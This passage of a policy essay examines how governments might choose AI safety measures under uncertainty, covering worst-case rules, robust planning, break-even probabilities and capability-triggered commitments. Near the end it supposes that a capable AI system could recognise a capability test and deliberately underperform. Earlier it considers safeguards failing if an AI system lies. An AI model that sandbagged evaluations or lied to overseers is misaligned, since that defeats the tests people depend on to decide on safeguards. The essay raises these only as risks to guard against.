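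For that purpose, his practical advice is good. He recommends that officials keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would show whether "15%" reflects mostly reassuring evidence or mostly ignorance, a distinction that made a large difference with the ten experts.

### Choosing a policy without probabilities

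Strat points out in *Making Decisions with Belief Functions* (2013, first presented in 1989) that when there isn't enough information, no theory can determine what people should do unless they add assumptions. Decision rules that don't use probabilities add assumptions about how cautious to be.

Suppose a government is choosing among three policies. The table gives invented losses, in trillions of dollars, for three possible futures. The loss of 50 from stopping AI development represents the benefits people would give up.

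| Policy | AI is harmless | AI is dangerous and tests catch it | AI is dangerous and tests miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Require tests | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Stop development | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Under the worst-case rule, or maximin, the government picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, so it stops development. An optimist who compares only the best outcomes would carry on. Under minimax regret, the government compares each policy with the best one for each future and picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. That also favours stopping, because the tests could turn out $950 trillion worse than stopping, while stopping could be at most $50 trillion worse than the best choice.

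Neither the optimist rule nor any of the cautious rules selects testing, although testing is within $1 trillion of the best policy in two of the three futures. Testing has a lower expected loss than stopping if the chance that AI is dangerous and the tests miss the danger is below about 4.9%. Officials who choose between testing and stopping are therefore taking a position on that chance, even if they don't state it.

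The rules often give different answers. Denœux compares five stocks, one of which can be ignored because it never does better than one of the others. Each of the remaining four comes first under at least one of five well-known rules, although the possible payoffs stay the same.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who advised Willis and colleagues, argues in his 2020 article *Maximin* that the worst-case rule is generally a terrible idea for regulation, because officials would give up large benefits to avoid remote dangers. But he thinks the rule can make sense when the worst case is catastrophic and officials can't assign probabilities to the outcomes. The difficult cases are those where avoiding the danger is very expensive or means giving up something extraordinarily good, such as a superintelligence that cured most diseases.

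The worst-case rule also assumes that the cautious policy works. If one country stopped development and a less careful one carried on, the loss in the last column could be 1,000 or more under all three policies, so the rule would give no reason to stop.

### Looking for a robust policy

Robert Lempert, a RAND researcher who worked on the 2024 assessment, helped develop an approach called robust decision making. Analysts use a computer to test a proposed plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions that make it fail, revise the plan and test it again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best for any one of them.

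Lempert and his colleagues used this approach with a water agency in southern California. They found that its plan would become very expensive if three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could then concentrate on how likely that combination was and what to do about it. It still had to think about probability, but for a much narrower question than how the climate would change.

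This is harder with superintelligence. Hydrologists can check their models against rivers and reservoirs, but nobody has a tested model of how a superintelligence would behave. The analysts would have to invent the futures, and a plan could look robust just because they hadn't thought of one in which it failed. Success in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures also wouldn't mean that a plan had a 90% chance of working, because the futures aren't a random sample of what might happen.

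Even so, searching for failures could help planners compare safeguards. If one safeguard depends on an AI system answering questions honestly and another doesn't, planners can see which would still work if the system lied. They can also see that using both is better than relying only on honest answers, even without knowing how likely the system is to lie.

### What probability would justify the cost?

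Another method is to find a measure's break-even probability, the lowest probability of disaster at which it would be worth its cost. The 0.02% threshold for the safety rule that would halve the risk, for example, comes from this formula:

break-even probability = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and cuts the risk by a tenth, and a government values the loss from a disaster at $1,000 trillion. The measure pays for itself if the probability of disaster is above 0.01%. A government that can only place the probability between 0.1% and 20% can therefore justify this measure, and can also reject one that breaks even at 30%.

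The value of the loss is debatable. American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million. For 8 billion people, that comes to roughly $100,000 trillion, without counting future generations. The measure would then break even at about 1 in a million.

How well the measure works is harder to settle. If it removed only a thousandth of the risk instead of a tenth, the break-even probability would rise from 0.01% to 1%, using the original $1,000 trillion. Nobody has tested a safety measure on a superintelligence, so the "tenth" may be as much of a guess as the probability it was supposed to replace. A supporter can make nearly any measure look worthwhile by being optimistic about how well it works, and the calculation doesn't reveal that optimism.

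### When the loss is infinite

Some people think human extinction would be infinitely bad, because it would destroy everything people might ever do. If they're right, break-even reasoning stops working, because any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite. A measure that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in a trillion and one that halved it would both be worth any finite cost, and the calculation couldn't show that the second was better.

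It would also justify spending everything on invented dangers, as long as nobody could prove that their probability was exactly zero. Stopping AI might also have a tiny chance of causing extinction, if AI would have prevented a deadly pandemic. There would then be infinite losses on both sides, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value.

Very large finite losses cause a milder version of the problem. Willis and colleagues mention an estimate that perhaps 80 trillion more people could live in the future. If each counts as much as a person alive today, lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in a billion is worth 80,000 lives. Hardly anyone could tell whether a policy lowered the risk by that much or raised it instead.

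The political scientist Joseph Nye, whom Willis and colleagues quote, objected that such reasoning creates a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Others reply that being born later doesn't make a person matter less. A government can take that reply seriously and still limit how much it spends on effects that nobody can measure.

One way to handle an infinite loss is to set a budget and choose the measures that most reduce the total probability of extinction. If the loss is the same in every case, its size doesn't affect the ranking, even if it is infinite. But officials would need to know how much each measure changes the probability, which is the kind of estimate they were trying to avoid.

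### Precaution has risks of its own

Measures against one danger can add to another, and a government that considers only the first can miss the harm it causes. After the Fukushima accident, Germany closed nuclear power stations early and replaced much of their electricity with power from coal. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

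Willis and colleagues use the idea of net risk, the risk left after accounting for a technology's benefits and any safety measures. They consider it relevant to AI but much less so to asteroids, which bring no benefits. Slowing AI development, for example, could delay new medicines or let a more reckless developer get ahead.

Delaying superintelligence can have a break-even point too. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a safe superintelligence could prevent 1% of those deaths, or 600,000. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, a one-year delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000. If a safe superintelligence could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower the chance by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

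These figures assume that superintelligence would work as hoped and that the extra year would be useful. A year's delay might lower the risk considerably if people spent it improving safety, but might not lower it at all if they only waited. The objection that precaution has downsides is therefore a good reason to ask what people would do with the delay. It isn't a general argument for carrying on, because carrying on also risks other people's lives.

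### Promises triggered by what AI can do

A government or company can decide in advance how it will respond to new evidence, instead of settling on a policy now. London's flood planners do something similar. Their Thames Estuary 2100 plan tracks sea level and other indicators so that they can bring forward or delay major works, such as replacing the Thames Barrier, depending on how fast the water rises.

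For AI, the equivalent is a commitment triggered by a capability. If tests show that a system can do a specified dangerous task, its developer must have certain safeguards in place before continuing. The task might be helping a novice make a biological weapon, or carrying out AI research without human help. The safeguards might include stronger protection against theft, limits on who can use the system, or a halt to training.

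In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. It hadn't established that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it couldn't rule that out. This is a sensible trigger under uncertainty, because a developer that waits for proof of danger may not act until after an attack.

People with different probabilities can sometimes agree on such a commitment. Someone who doubts that AI will ever acquire a dangerous ability may accept the promise because they expect it never to take effect, and someone who expects the ability soon wants the safeguards ready. Agreement is harder if the sceptic expects powerful AI to arrive but doubts that it will cause a catastrophe, as the typical sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study does.

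The main weakness of these commitments is that they depend on somebody detecting the ability in time to respond. Suppose the length of task that AI can finish grows about tenfold a year, and the safeguards take a year to build. If developers test for the ability only every six months, the task length could grow about 32-fold between the last test below the trigger and the day the safeguards are ready. The trigger would therefore have to be set at about a thirtieth of the dangerous level, and nobody knows what that level is.

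Setting the trigger lower gives more time but causes more false alarms, and therefore more unnecessary precautions. A capable system might also recognize a test and deliberately do badly on it. London's planners have an easier job because the sea rises by millimetres a year and they can measure its level reliably.

A commitment also needs someone to enforce it. Under a voluntary policy, the company has the final say in a dispute like the one between METR and Anthropic over the July 2026 models. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This makes commercial sense, but it could weaken the commitment as the danger increases. An outside body with the power to run the tests and stop the work would make the commitment much more credible, though the commitment would still depend on the tests.
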